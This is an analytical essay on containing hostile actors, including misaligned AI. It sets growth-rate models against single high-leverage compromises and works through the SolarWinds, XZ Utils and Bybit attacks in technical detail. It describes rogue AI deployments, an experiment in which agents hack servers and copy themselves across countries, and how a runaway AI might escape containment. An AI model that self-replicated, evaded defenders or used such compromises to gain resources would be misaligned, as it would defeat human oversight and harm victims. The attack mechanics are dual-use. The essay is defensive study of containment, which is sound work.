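# Single high-leverage compromises as resource jumps, and what they mean for growth-rate models of containment

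## What is the difference between a resource jump and gradual compounding?

In the study of AI risk, containment means keeping a hostile actor's resources below the level at which nobody could stop it. The actor might be a criminal gang, a state's hackers, or a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers never intended. Resources are whatever the actor can put to work, such as money, computers or stolen passwords. The actor starts from a foothold, the small set of machines, accounts or money it first controls, and can grow in two ways. In gradual compounding, the resources it already has produce more at a roughly steady rate, as when the income from one rented computer pays for a second. In a resource jump, a single successful action brings in many times what the actor held or spent before it.

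Researchers who worry about losing control of AI often start from a modest case, in which a small misaligned AI on a few stolen machines grows faster than people can contain it. In early 2026, the evaluation group METR studied AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that those agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version of this threat, used in four runs of a crisis exercise built by the policy institute RAND. Participants play the US National Security Council and must respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

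Part of the scenario now works in the laboratory. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still listed identity checks among the obstacles, because models could not reliably pass those required for access to cloud computing. Three months later Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, had models break into computers instead of renting them. They gave one prompt to an agent on a machine in Canada, which ran a model anyone can download. The agent hacked a server in the United States, copied its model and control software there, and started the copy. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy to a server in India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. However, the researchers had built a weakness into each target and left out the usual defences.

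### The growth-rate model

The usual way to put numbers on the worry is a growth equation. Write x for the actor's resources, g for the rate at which they grow, and c for the rate at which defenders remove them, by evicting the intruder, revoking its access or seizing what it holds. Then

dx/dt = (g − c)x

and the resources at time t are x₀e^((g−c)t), where x₀ is the foothold. Biologists use the same equation for animal populations, with births in place of g and deaths in place of c, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on how fast AI might improve itself, introduces it that way. If g is below c, the actor dwindles. If g is above c, it grows exponentially, at least until it runs short of something and the curve flattens. Call the level past which nobody can stop the actor the threshold, K. The time until the actor gets there is ln(K/x₀)/(g − c).

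That formula is convenient for planning a defence. The starting size hardly matters, because halving the foothold delays the actor by only one doubling time, so the outcome depends almost entirely on g and c. The actor also has to pass through every size between x₀ and K, so defenders who keep measuring x can notice the growth before x reaches K and work on raising c.

The value of g for a runaway AI is hard to estimate, and copying speed is a poor guide to it. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per copy, and if every copy made another each hour, one would become about a thousand in ten hours. But even against planted weaknesses, the model in the four-country chain produced a working copy in only a third of the attempts it did not refuse. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck in the real world would probably be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with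 suitable graphics chips. An AI that rents its machines would instead be limited by its income. One suitable machine costs $1–2 an hour, so $10,000 rents seven to fourteen of them for a month. For the money to double in that month, each machine would have to earn twice its rent.

Ordinary hacking provides some evidence about c. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the break-ins that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median intruder went undetected for 14 days, but in espionage cases the median was 122 days. Suppose that removal happens at a constant rate and immediately follows detection, which is a generous assumption for the defenders. Consider an actor whose resources would double every month if left alone. If it loses half of its stolen machines in 14 days, it ends the month with about 45% of what it started with. If losing half takes 122 days, it ends the month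 with about 170%. The growth rate g is the same in both cases, so whether the actor shrinks or grows depends only on how long it goes undetected.

Proposals for fighting a rogue AI fit into the same equation. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) discusses two of Vermeer's ideas. One is a "hunter/killer" AI that finds and deletes the rogue, which would raise c, though it would probably need to be as unconstrained as the rogue itself. The other is "digital vermin", software that quickly fills up machines and competes with the rogue for them, which would lower g. The paper also distinguishes containing a rogue AI from neutralising it. An AI on disconnected machines may stay dormant and survive, and people will be strongly tempted to reconnect them. In that case x is small but not zero, and growth can resume as soon as g recovers.

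*AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off a well-known AI forecast, illustrates the model. Rogue AIs earn money, spend it on computing power for more copies, and lose some copies to government shutdowns. Their number grows from about 100,000 in November 2026 to about a million the next spring, a net doubling every six or seven weeks.

The research group EleutherAI has a more elaborate model, in which cooperative and uncooperative AI labour compete to build the next generation of AI systems. The uncooperative share starts at 5%. It grows by reproducing itself and by "leakage", the uncooperative behaviour that cooperative developers produce by accident, and it shrinks as developers find and fix misbehaviour. Under the central estimates, it settles at around 25%. EleutherAI describes failure in this model as "generally smooth, but not necessarily slow", with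 no single event that decides the outcome. Failure is smooth because every quantity in the equations changes continuously, at rates that are fixed or drift gradually, so the uncooperative share cannot multiply overnight.

### Seventeen doublings in one step

An actor with $10,000 that wants $1.5 billion would have to multiply its money by 150,000, which is a little over 17 doublings. At one doubling a month, this would take about 17 months, and defenders would have all that time to notice.

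One doubling a month is also very fast. According to the research group Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, 17 doublings would take about ten years. Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, and at that pace 17 doublings would take nearly thirteen years.

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in minutes, rather than building up that sum gradually. The FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit's employees realised that something was wrong only after the transfer, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*.

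A resource jump skips the intermediate values that even very fast growth passes through. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also treats equations of the form dA/dt = kA^r with r above 1, where growth keeps accelerating until the curve becomes vertical at a finite date, but someone watching that curve would still see the slope steepen first. The more basic difference is that compounding gains are proportional to what the actor already has, while the gain from a jump depends mostly on what the victim has, or on how many others rely on the victim. Defenders can therefore infer little about the size of a jump from the attacker's own size.

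There is no natural cutoff between gradual compounding and a resource jump. A theft that doubles a gang's money is ordinary growth, one that multiplies it by a thousand is clearly a jump, and the cases in between are harder to classify.

### What attackers break into

The recorded jumps rely on a few technical arrangements. One is the software update, a new version of a program that its maker sends to everyone who runs it. Many machines install updates without further checks because they come from the maker. Another is the open-source dependency, a freely available piece of code that programmers include in their own programs instead of writing it again. Sometimes only one or two volunteers wrote it. In both cases, many users depend on one supplier, and attacking a supplier to reach its users is called a supply-chain attack. The standard examples are SolarWinds for updates, a Texas company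 whose network-management program Orion was widely used across the US government, and XZ Utils for dependencies, a small compression tool in many Linux systems.

A zero-day flaw is a software weakness that attackers know about before the software's maker has a fix. Such flaws are no longer rare. Kutscher reports that, on average, the first attack comes seven days before the fix is released.

A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that lets an intruder return without passing the normal checks, and it can outlast the flaw that first let them in. Hackers whom the White House linked to China's Ministry of State Security broke into Microsoft Exchange mail servers through flaws in the software. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), explains that the tools they installed kept working after the servers' owners had patched those flaws.

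In cryptocurrency, a private key is the secret number that authorises payments from an account. Anyone who has the key can spend the money, and no bank can reverse the payment. A multi-signature wallet guards against the theft of a single key by releasing money only when several people have each approved the payment with their own keys.

### How much the attacker really gains

News reports of a large compromise tend to lead with the number of people or machines it could have affected. That number is the reach: everything the compromise could in principle touch, whether or not the attacker used it. Attackers exploit only part of their reach, sometimes for lack of staff and sometimes because every extra victim is another chance of discovery. Defenders then take some of it back. What counts for containment is the remainder:

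usable gain = reach × share exploited × share kept

The leverage ratio is this usable gain divided by what the attacker spent and held beforehand. In an invented example, a poisoned update reaches 20,000 machines, intruders use 200 of them, and defenders evict the intruders from 150 of those within a few weeks. The usable gain is 50 machines. If the operation took up the equivalent of ten machines, the leverage ratio is 5. Dividing all 20,000 machines reached by ten would instead give 2,000.

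The share of a gain that an actor keeps depends on when one measures it. Kutscher describes the BRICKSTORM backdoor, which stayed in victims' networks for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so they cannot reconstruct how the intruder got in. Stolen money moves faster, and by the time the FBI asked exchanges to block the Bybit funds, five days after the theft, the thieves had already converted some of them and spread them over thousands of addresses. Even a short hold can be enough if the actor uses it to convert what it stole into something defenders cannot take back.

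Stolen assets may also be in a form that is hard to use. At $2 an hour, $1.5 billion would cover a year's rental of about 85,000 of the machines used in Air and colleagues' experiment, but only from sellers willing to accept that much stolen cryptocurrency without asking where it came from.

The denominator needs as much care. Dividing $1.5 billion by $10,000 gives a ratio of 150,000, but the thieves who robbed Bybit had more than $10,000 behind them. They belonged to a unit of North Korea's main foreign intelligence service, according to the Wilson Center, and the FBI had been monitoring the group since 2022, as SecurityWeek reported in *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge*. If the unit had cost $50 million by the day of the theft (again an invented figure), the ratio drops to 30, even if the thieves kept every dollar. The SolarWinds intruders were inside the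 company's network as early as January 2019, GAO found, and then had to get from there into the agencies that used its software.

A jump may be the last step of years of investment in skill, access and other people's trust. A count of machines and money includes none of these, so x looks flat until it jumps. The ratio of gains to costs should also include the costs of failed operations. However, charging all of a team's costs to one theft, such as the Bybit theft, makes the ratio too small if the team goes on to rob others. A better measure would compare all of a group's gains with all of its costs over the same years, but outsiders rarely have the figures.

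Preparing for a jump could be hard or easy for an AI. A misaligned AI on a few stolen machines has no intelligence service behind it, and if jumps really take years of preparation, defenders have years to find it. On the other hand, every copy of a trained model has the model's hacking skill, and the developer has already paid for the training, so the AI might need few resources of its own before a jump.

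The equation dx/dt = (g − c)x has no term for a resource jump. How much this matters depends on how often a single action yields a very large usable gain, and on how the possibility of such gains affects the comparison between g and c.

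## What did the SolarWinds and XZ Utils intruders invest, and what did they gain?

The SolarWinds intruders spent more than a year inside one company, delivered a malicious update to thousands of its customers, and spied on about a hundred organisations. The XZ Utils attackers spent more than two years earning a volunteer's trust. They came close to having a backdoor into many of the world's Linux servers but, as far as anyone knows, gained almost nothing.

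### Two years of access at SolarWinds

In 2020 SolarWinds had more than 300,000 customers, about 33,000 of whom used Orion, its network-management program, according to company figures in Krebs on Security (2020). Such programs are useful to intruders because the servers they run on can usually reach much of the rest of the network.

SolarWinds initially dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 4, 2019, according to TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019*. Its chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, later said that the intruders had been probing the network since January 2019, according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds CEO* (2021). In May 2021 the company still did not know how they had got in, but it suspected a zero-day flaw in another company's product, guessed passwords or a trick played on an employee.

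The intruders used stolen login details to study the company for at least nine months. They read employees' email and moved files that probably contained source code. Another file may have held customer portal data, including the network addresses of registered Orion servers, which would help anyone choosing targets.

In October 2019 the intruders slipped harmless code into Orion to test whether the method worked without attracting attention, as Defense One's *Tech exec to Congress* (2021) reported. The test succeeded. For the real attack, they planted a tool in the company's build system, the automated process that assembles source code into a finished product. The tool added the malicious code during assembly and left the source code unchanged, so a programmer rereading the source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then digitally signed the result. Customers' machines check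 this signature to confirm that an update comes from its maker, and this update had come from SolarWinds. The company later replaced the certificate behind its signatures, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*.

The malware was in place by February 2020, and customers downloaded the tainted updates between March and June. TechTarget reported that the intruders removed their malware from SolarWinds in June.

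According to Palo Alto Networks, a security firm that was itself a target, each infected server looked up an internet address, and the look-up contained information that identified the organisation. By its account, the attackers then chose the organisations that interested them, took further steps to enter those networks, and permanently turned off nearly all the other backdoors. *How Should the U.S. Respond to the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Hacks?* (Alperovitch and Ward, 2021) gives the share as 99 percent of potential victims.

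In the networks they kept, the attackers looked for passwords, certificates and other credentials that would let them read information as if they were its owners. For this reason, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the whole campaign an attack on identity in his written testimony to the US Senate (*Strengthening the Nation's Cybersecurity*, 2021). Anne Neuberger, who was leading the US government's response, said at a White House briefing that any file or email on a compromised network was probably exposed (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor*, 2021).

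The campaign was discovered because the attackers broke into a security firm. FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, had installed the Orion update. In November 2020, a Mandiant analyst investigated a routine alert that many others would have ignored, according to Zetter's *Sun Stroke*. FireEye traced the intrusion to Orion and warned SolarWinds on December 12, according to SolarWinds' regulatory filings in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020). SolarWinds publicly disclosed the breach the next day.

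Investigators at the US Justice Department had earlier suspected a flaw in SolarWinds' software and pointed the company to a specific file. SolarWinds' engineers found nothing, and the two sides stopped talking after some weeks, according to Wired's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*. Palo Alto Networks had also blocked an intrusion attempt on one of its own SolarWinds servers, but this did not expose the campaign either.

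Defenders closed the original backdoor quickly. Within four days of the announcement, FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy had taken over a domain that the malware contacted for instructions. CyberScoop reported that the malware would shut itself down if the domain returned certain addresses. The defenders apparently used an off switch that the attackers had built into the malware.

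That did not remove intruders who had already moved further into a network. By then the backdoor had been open in some networks for six to nine months, and Smith warned that the attackers could have used the time to create other ways in. GAO reported that CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, expected that removing them would be highly complex and challenging.

### From 18,000 downloads to about 100 victims

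SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had downloaded a tainted version of its software, and this is the figure most often cited for the attack. The company later complained that news reports had treated it as the number of customers hacked. In the formula for usable gain, 18,000 is the reach.

Estimates of how many organisations the attackers actually entered are far lower. SecurityWeek's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access Vector* cites early reports of more than 250. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, gave a much smaller number in a television interview, according to CRN's *Kevin Mandia*. Microsoft, the US government and SolarWinds each made their own count.

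| Organisations entered | Source of the number | What it covers | Share of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 250 | Early reports, in SecurityWeek | Organisations breached | Over 1.4% |
| About 50 | Mandia, in CRN | Organisations "genuinely impacted" | 0.3% |
| 60 | Microsoft, in Smith | Microsoft customers whose data the attackers probably read | 0.3% |
| 9 agencies and about 100 companies | Neuberger, at the White House | US victims of the whole campaign | 0.6% |
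| Fewer than 100 | SolarWinds | Customers hacked through the Orion update | Under 0.6% |

People usually cite the last two numbers when they say that the attackers exploited roughly 0.5% of their reach. The numbers are close partly by coincidence, because they count different things. The government's count leaves out victims abroad, of which Microsoft had found several, and includes organisations that the attackers entered by routes other than Orion. Smith calls Orion the principal way in but thinks the attackers may have used up to a dozen, including password guessing and attacks on other suppliers.

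SolarWinds' own estimate covers only the Orion route. The company used a sample of internet look-up records to estimate how many customers' servers had communicated with the attackers. It had an obvious interest in a low number, but outside estimates were similar.

All the counts probably miss some victims. Microsoft could see the attackers only when they moved from a victim's own machines to Microsoft's cloud services, so it could not see intruders who stayed on those machines. Smith told the Senate that analyzing only the known victims would introduce selection bias.

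The figure of 18,000 is also uncertain, because it includes customers who downloaded the update but never installed it, and others who installed it on servers without internet access, where the malware could not contact the attackers. SolarWinds did not say how many customers fell into these groups. If half did, the attackers exploited about 1.1% of the organisations they could have entered. Any figure between 0.3% and 1.5% is defensible, so they passed over at least 98% of those organisations.

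A share of organisations is also a poor measure of the share of value. To a foreign intelligence service, nine federal agencies are worth far more than nine average Orion customers. Half of the victims that Microsoft notified were information and communication technology companies, and Neuberger warned that attackers could use such companies' products to launch further intrusions. If the attackers chose well, half a percent of the organisations may have held much of what they wanted.

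How much the intruders kept also depends on whether one counts access or information. Their access shrank once the defenders knew where to look, and by May 2021 SolarWinds believed that the intruders were no longer active in its own systems. In espionage, the share of access kept falls towards zero, but the share of information kept stays close to 100% because nobody can take back a document that a spy has already copied.

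### Why use so few of the backdoors?

The attackers may have wanted only a few targets, lacked the people to exploit more, or feared that more intrusions would give them away.

The SolarWinds intruders certainly preferred some targets to others. Neuberger said that several of the agencies were of high interest to a foreign intelligence service. Michael Daniel, who heads an association of security companies, wrote for the Aspen Institute that a limited number of targets and a willingness to wait are hallmarks of an advanced organisation.

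Neither a preference for certain targets nor a shortage of staff explains why the SolarWinds intruders turned off their other backdoors. They could have kept those backdoors for later, since an unused backdoor needs no staff and a network that was uninteresting in 2020 might have become interesting by 2022.

Fear of detection better explains why the attackers selected only roughly 100 of the 18,000 organisations. Alperovitch and Ward think the attackers probably calculated that they would stay hidden longer in a few valuable networks if they gave up the rest. The known detections support this. At least three of the selected organisations noticed something: the Justice Department, Palo Alto Networks and FireEye. At that rate, 18,000 intrusions would have led to more than 500 detections, and one was enough to expose the whole operation. This estimate is crude because two of the three are security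 firms, which are more alert than most victims. But even if the typical victim were fifty times less likely to notice, the attackers could have expected about ten detections.

The backdoors that the SolarWinds attackers left idle were much less likely to expose them than the ones they used. Thousands of organisations had the backdoor installed for months, and FireEye found it only after the attackers had used it to break into FireEye's own network.

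Staffing must also have limited the intruders, because people carried out these intrusions by hand. More copies of an AI could make up for a shortage of staff, but each extra intrusion would still be another chance for someone to notice.

This caution makes sense only while there is a secret to protect. According to Alperovitch and Ward, the attack on Microsoft Exchange mail servers in early 2021 probably began as limited espionage too. When the hackers learned in late February that Microsoft was about to fix the flaws they were using, they scanned practically the whole internet and broke into every vulnerable server they could find before the fix arrived. Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Responsible Cyber Offense* that the hackers compromised about ten times as many networks as the SolarWinds attackers.

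The exploited share is therefore partly the attacker's choice, and it depends on how long the attacker expects the access to last. Treating 0.5% as a constant in a model of containment would be a mistake. An attacker that expects to lose access within days has little reason to hold back, so a defence that threatens fast removal could provoke the kind of mass exploitation that happened with Exchange.

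### What did SolarWinds cost the attackers?

The best-known estimate of the effort comes from Smith, who told the Senate hearing that at least a thousand very skilled engineers had worked on the campaign. He said Microsoft reached that figure by estimating how many people would be needed for all the engineering steps it had seen, Defense One reported.

Microsoft's estimate of a thousand engineers is an educated guess from outside the operation. Microsoft was also one of the victims, and a high estimate makes its own breach less embarrassing. The estimate also covers the whole campaign, which used many ways in, so the Orion part must have taken fewer engineers.

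According to ITPro's *Microsoft*, an article on Smith's interview with CBS, the attackers rewrote 4,032 lines of code in a product with millions. A handful of good programmers could write that much in a few months, but the code was a small part of the job. The attackers also had to get into SolarWinds, learn how its build system worked, test the insertion, sort through thousands of infected organisations and then run about a hundred separate intrusions without being noticed.

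Estimates of the time also vary. Neuberger thought the operation took months to plan and execute. SolarWinds later said that almost two years passed between the first probing and the discovery.

If the true effort lay somewhere between 30 people for two years and 1,000 people for one year, it took 60 to 1,000 person-years to get into about 100 organisations, or 0.6 to 10 person-years each. Ten person-years is a lot of effort to get into an average company, though possibly still a little for access to the US Treasury's email, and 0.6 is little for either.

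It is also unclear how SolarWinds should count as a resource jump. The attacker's reach clearly jumped, from one company's network to as many as 18,000 organisations in about three months. But the leverage ratio also depends on what the attacker had beforehand. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to GAO, though Russia denied involvement (Fox, 2021, *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*). Such a service has a large staff and many other sources, so even a large success may have added only modestly to its resources.

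### How "Jia Tan" took over XZ Utils

The XZ Utils attackers needed much less to start. The account below relies mainly on *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which reconstructs the operation from public emails and code changes.

Lasse Collin had designed the XZ file format with others between 2005 and 2008, and still maintained the software as an unpaid hobby. On October 29, 2021, someone using the name "Jia Tan" sent him a small, harmless improvement. Jia Tan then sent more, and Collin began accepting them in February 2022.

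From April 2022, two other strangers pressured Collin. "Jigar Kumar" complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and that nothing would improve without a new maintainer, the person who decides what goes into the software. Collin answered on June 8 that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do and Jia Tan might get a bigger role. On June 21 "Dennis Ens" suggested that Collin hand over part of the work, and eight days later Collin described Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer already. The email addresses of several of these people appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so the attackers probably invented the people to push Collin into sharing control.

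By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023 they published their first release and arranged for Google's automated bug-finding service to send them its reports on XZ. In June another unknown contributor, "Hans Jansen", supplied a change that made part of the program faster and that the backdoor later relied on. In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the project's website to a location they controlled.

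Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted about 690 changes to XZ under the name Jia Tan. Two timestamps from June 2023 are 90 minutes apart, but their time zones differ by five hours, which led Colomar to think that at least two people used the account. This is weak evidence, because anyone can change the time zone on a computer.

If each change took two hours (a figure assumed for illustration), the 690 changes would add up to about eight months of full-time work for one person. Designing the backdoor and creating fake supporters took more time, so the whole operation may have required a few person-years. That is far less than the effort behind SolarWinds on any plausible estimate. Much of the effort went into useful work on XZ, which the attackers had to do properly to earn Collin's trust.

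### Thirty-four days

On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor to XZ, hidden in test files. These files contain deliberately odd data to check that the program can handle it, so nobody expects to be able to read them. Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 the next day. The script that activated the backdoor was only in the packaged download, so people who reviewed the public source code would not have seen it.

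The real target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use XZ itself, but several Linux distributions (packaged versions of Linux, such as Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora) modify it to work with a system component called systemd, whose library loaded XZ's. The attackers could therefore send a hidden command at the start of a login and have the server run it without a password.

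The backdoor relied on systemd's library loading XZ. On February 29 a developer proposed that the library stop doing so, as part of a general effort to slim it down, and the project adopted the change on March 5. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the attackers knew this was coming and rushed. Meanwhile, a tool that checks programs for memory errors had started to report errors on Red Hat's systems that pointed to the backdoor. Jia Tan published a misleading fix, then released version 5.6.1 on March 9 with a backdoor that no longer caused the errors.

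The attackers also lobbied Linux distributions to adopt their release. Jia Tan wrote to a Fedora developer about including it. "Hans Jansen" reappeared on March 25 to ask Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and other unknown accounts supported the request. On March 28 Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to adopt it.

That same day Andres Freund, a developer who says he is not a security researcher, reported the backdoor to Debian. His public message a day later, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), explains how he found it. Over several weeks he had noticed the memory errors and seen that logins on his Debian systems used a surprising amount of processor time. He timed a failed login at 0.299 seconds without the new XZ and 0.807 seconds with it. The backdoor spent the extra half second searching the computer's memory for the functions it would replace. Freund first suspected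 that someone had compromised Debian's copy, but then he found the same code in the original.

The attackers prepared for 848 days, from their first harmless patch to the release of XZ Utils 5.6.0. The backdoor then lasted 34 days before the public warning, and Debian went back to an older version the same day.

### What would the XZ backdoor have reached?

Neither Freund's message nor the timeline reports that the attackers ever used the backdoor. Few machines had it. Freund wrote that distributions had not yet widely adopted the two versions, and that those that had were mostly pre-release. These were Debian's development versions, Fedora's development version and the beta of Fedora 40. Linux Compatible also lists security notices from Kali, Arch and Gentoo.

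A notice did not always mean that attackers could get in. Arch, Gentoo and NixOS do not connect OpenSSH to systemd in the way the attack required. The malicious script also installed the backdoor only on Linux machines with the common 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, and only when someone was building a package for Debian, Fedora or a related distribution. Windows computers, Macs and phones were never at risk, nor were servers that ran the existing stable releases of Debian or Ubuntu.

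Those servers were presumably what the attackers wanted. Distributions publish a stable version after a period of testing, and organisations often keep it on their servers for years. If XZ 5.6.1 had reached the next stable releases, the attackers could have run commands on any affected server that accepted logins from the internet. There would almost certainly have been many more of these servers than there were Orion servers at the 18,000 organisations in the SolarWinds case.

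There are reasons to discount this. Because of the change to systemd, only releases with the new XZ and the old systemd library would have been open to the attack. The attackers would probably also have used the backdoor sparingly. Applying the exploited share from SolarWinds to a hypothetical total of a million servers gives 5,000 exploited servers.

The share could be higher because the XZ backdoor was quieter when idle. Orion's malware contacted its operators from every connected server that ran it, while the XZ backdoor waited for a command. The XZ intruders would therefore have had less reason to disable the backdoor on servers they did not need yet. The half-second delay would still have been a reason to do so, but they might have fixed it in a later version.

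They might also have used XZ to prepare a larger attack. On March 20, 2024, Collin proposed a change that would have listed Jia Tan as a maintainer of the XZ code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which would have made it easier for Jia Tan to send changes to the kernel. There is no sign that Collin knew what Jia Tan was doing.

### Preparation that defenders could not count

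Someone counting the machines these attackers controlled would have seen very little for a long time. The SolarWinds intruders held parts of one company's network for about 14 months before the first tainted update went out. Jia Tan had an email address and a good reputation. In both cases, x stays almost flat and then jumps.

Defenders could at least have stopped the preparation at SolarWinds. The intruders were using stolen login details on systems they had no right to access, and better monitoring might have caught them in 2019. In the equation, c could have acted on them.

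Defenders of XZ had nothing to remove until February 2024. Sending improvements to a volunteer project is legal and welcome, and most of Jia Tan's early patches look fine even in retrospect. Impatient emails to maintainers are common too. A defender trying to stop the attack in 2022 would have had to judge the motives of a helpful stranger. Removal rates measured on stolen machines, such as those Mandiant's data suggest, do not apply to an attacker who is still a trusted colleague.

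### How near was the near miss?

It was certainly unlikely that this particular person would discover the backdoor by noticing a half-second delay. But many other people were using and testing the same software, so the story does not prove that the world was lucky that anyone discovered it.

If a thousand developers had each had a 0.2% chance of following up an oddity before the stable releases, the chance that at least one would have done so is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. If only five people had been in a position to notice, each with a 2% chance, the chance of discovery would have been about 10%. Accounts of a discovery in either case would describe one persistent person and a lucky clue.

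Some evidence supports the optimistic version. Red Hat's tools had flagged errors in the backdoor's code more than three weeks before Freund's report, and people at several distributions were looking into problems with the new release. But Jia Tan's misleading fix had dealt with those errors well enough for Debian to adopt 5.6.1 on March 27. Finding an oddity is also easier than recognising it as an attack. SolarWinds' engineers investigated the Justice Department's suspicions and found nothing.

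One outcome reveals little about how often defenders catch attacks like the one on XZ. Let p be the chance that they catch such an attack before it reaches stable releases, and suppose that before XZ every value of p from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. After one success for the defenders, the probability density of p is 2p. The best estimate is then two in three, but the 95% range runs from 16% to 99%. Counting SolarWinds as a failure, since nobody caught the tainted update before it shipped, lowers the estimate to one in two and changes the range to 9% to 91%. This second estimate also relies on the poor assumption that p is the same for a company's build system and a volunteer's hobby project.

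More cases would narrow the range, but the known cases are a skewed sample. The timeline describes XZ as apparently the first serious *known* supply-chain attack on widely used open-source software. If other backdoors are still in place, defenders look more successful than they are. Attempts that fail early leave little trace, which biases the sample in the other direction. A maintainer who ignored a pushy stranger in 2022 would have had no reason to report it.

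## How did one approved transaction cost Bybit $1.5 billion, and how much can such thieves keep?

Thieves stole $1.5 billion from Bybit only 17 days after the first known break-in, whereas the XZ attackers had prepared for more than two years. The thieves altered a web page so that the people who held the private keys to the exchange's wallet approved a transaction they did not understand. The thieves never obtained the keys themselves. By early 2026 defenders had frozen or recovered less than a tenth of the money.

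### From a developer's laptop to the signing page

Bybit kept about 400,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a cold wallet, which stores funds offline. At least three people had to sign before any of it could move. They prepared and signed transfers on the website of Safe, the company that supplied the multi-signature wallet.

On February 4, 2025, a Safe developer downloaded what looked like a stock-trading simulator. It contained malware that contacted a web address registered two days earlier, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist*, which summarises Safe's investigation. The attackers probably tricked the developer into downloading the program. In earlier attacks, the same group had approached developers on Telegram and asked for help with a faulty project.

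The developer was one of very few people at Safe with high-level access. The attackers took over sessions where the developer had already logged in to Amazon's cloud service, which stored Safe's website, so they did not have to pass the second login check. They also kept to the developer's working hours to avoid standing out.

On February 19 the thieves added their own code to the signing page. According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), the security firm Sygnia found that this code acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet or from one other address, which probably belonged to the thieves. Two days later Bybit's staff began a routine transfer out of the cold wallet, and the thieves emptied it, then restored the original code two minutes later. Sygnia found the altered code on every machine used for signing, but no evidence of a break-in at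 Bybit itself.

The FBI calls the North Korean operation behind the theft TraderTraitor. Others use the name Lazarus Group, often for a wider set of North Korean hackers.

The founder of another security company told The Block that the attackers could have robbed anyone who used Safe, but waited for a very profitable transfer. If so, they could reach every wallet managed through the page but robbed only one. Robbing a smaller wallet on February 19 would probably have exposed the code before Bybit's staff used it. The SolarWinds intruders had been similarly selective.

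Seventeen days is not much longer than the 14 days that the median intruder went undetected in Mandiant's 2025 cases. If defenders find half of the remaining intruders every 14 days, about 43% are still undetected after 17. A group could therefore fail in most of its attempts and still make a fortune from one success. The intruders at Safe probably had better odds because they took care to blend in. They must also have done some of the work before February 4, such as finding out which supplier Bybit used and choosing a developer to trick.

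### What the signers approved

A wallet of this type is a program on the blockchain, the shared public record of a cryptocurrency's transactions. Bybit's wallet had two parts. One held the money and a pointer to the other, which contained the rules, such as who could sign and how many signatures a transaction needed.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what the altered page did. When a Bybit signer went to approve the transfer, the page saved a copy of it and sent a different instruction to the signer's device. Once the signer approved that instruction, the page restored the original transfer and attached the new signature to it. The next signer therefore saw an ordinary transfer waiting for approval. Safe's server did not check that the signature matched the transfer, though Safe appears to have added that check since.

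The substituted instruction made the wallet run a small program that the attackers had written. The program's only function overwrote the pointer, but it was named "transfer" and the amount was zero, so the instruction resembled an ordinary payment. From then on the wallet used rules set by the attackers, who could withdraw everything.

Bybit's signers approved a change in who controlled the wallet, not a payment of $1.5 billion, and the size of the theft depended only on how much the wallet held. The change would also have removed any cap on transfers in the wallet's old rules.

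Besides the web page, the signers could check their hardware wallets, small devices that hold private keys and have their own screens. Rivas and colleagues show that some models would have displayed a slightly different transaction, with a 1 instead of a 0 in the field for the type of operation. Most of the rest was a long string of digits that few people could interpret. In January, Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction that also had a 1 in that field, so even an attentive signer might have accepted it. An investigator quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says that the signers approved the transaction without checking the full details on the device.

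Bybit also had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals. Another expert in the same article said that such systems look for unusual patterns, and that a transaction can look normal when authorised people have been tricked into approving it.

### Why three signatures did not help

Requiring several signatures protects a wallet well if an attacker has to defeat each signer separately. Suppose a wallet requires three signatures, and a thief has a 10% chance of stealing each signer's key. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting all three keys is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

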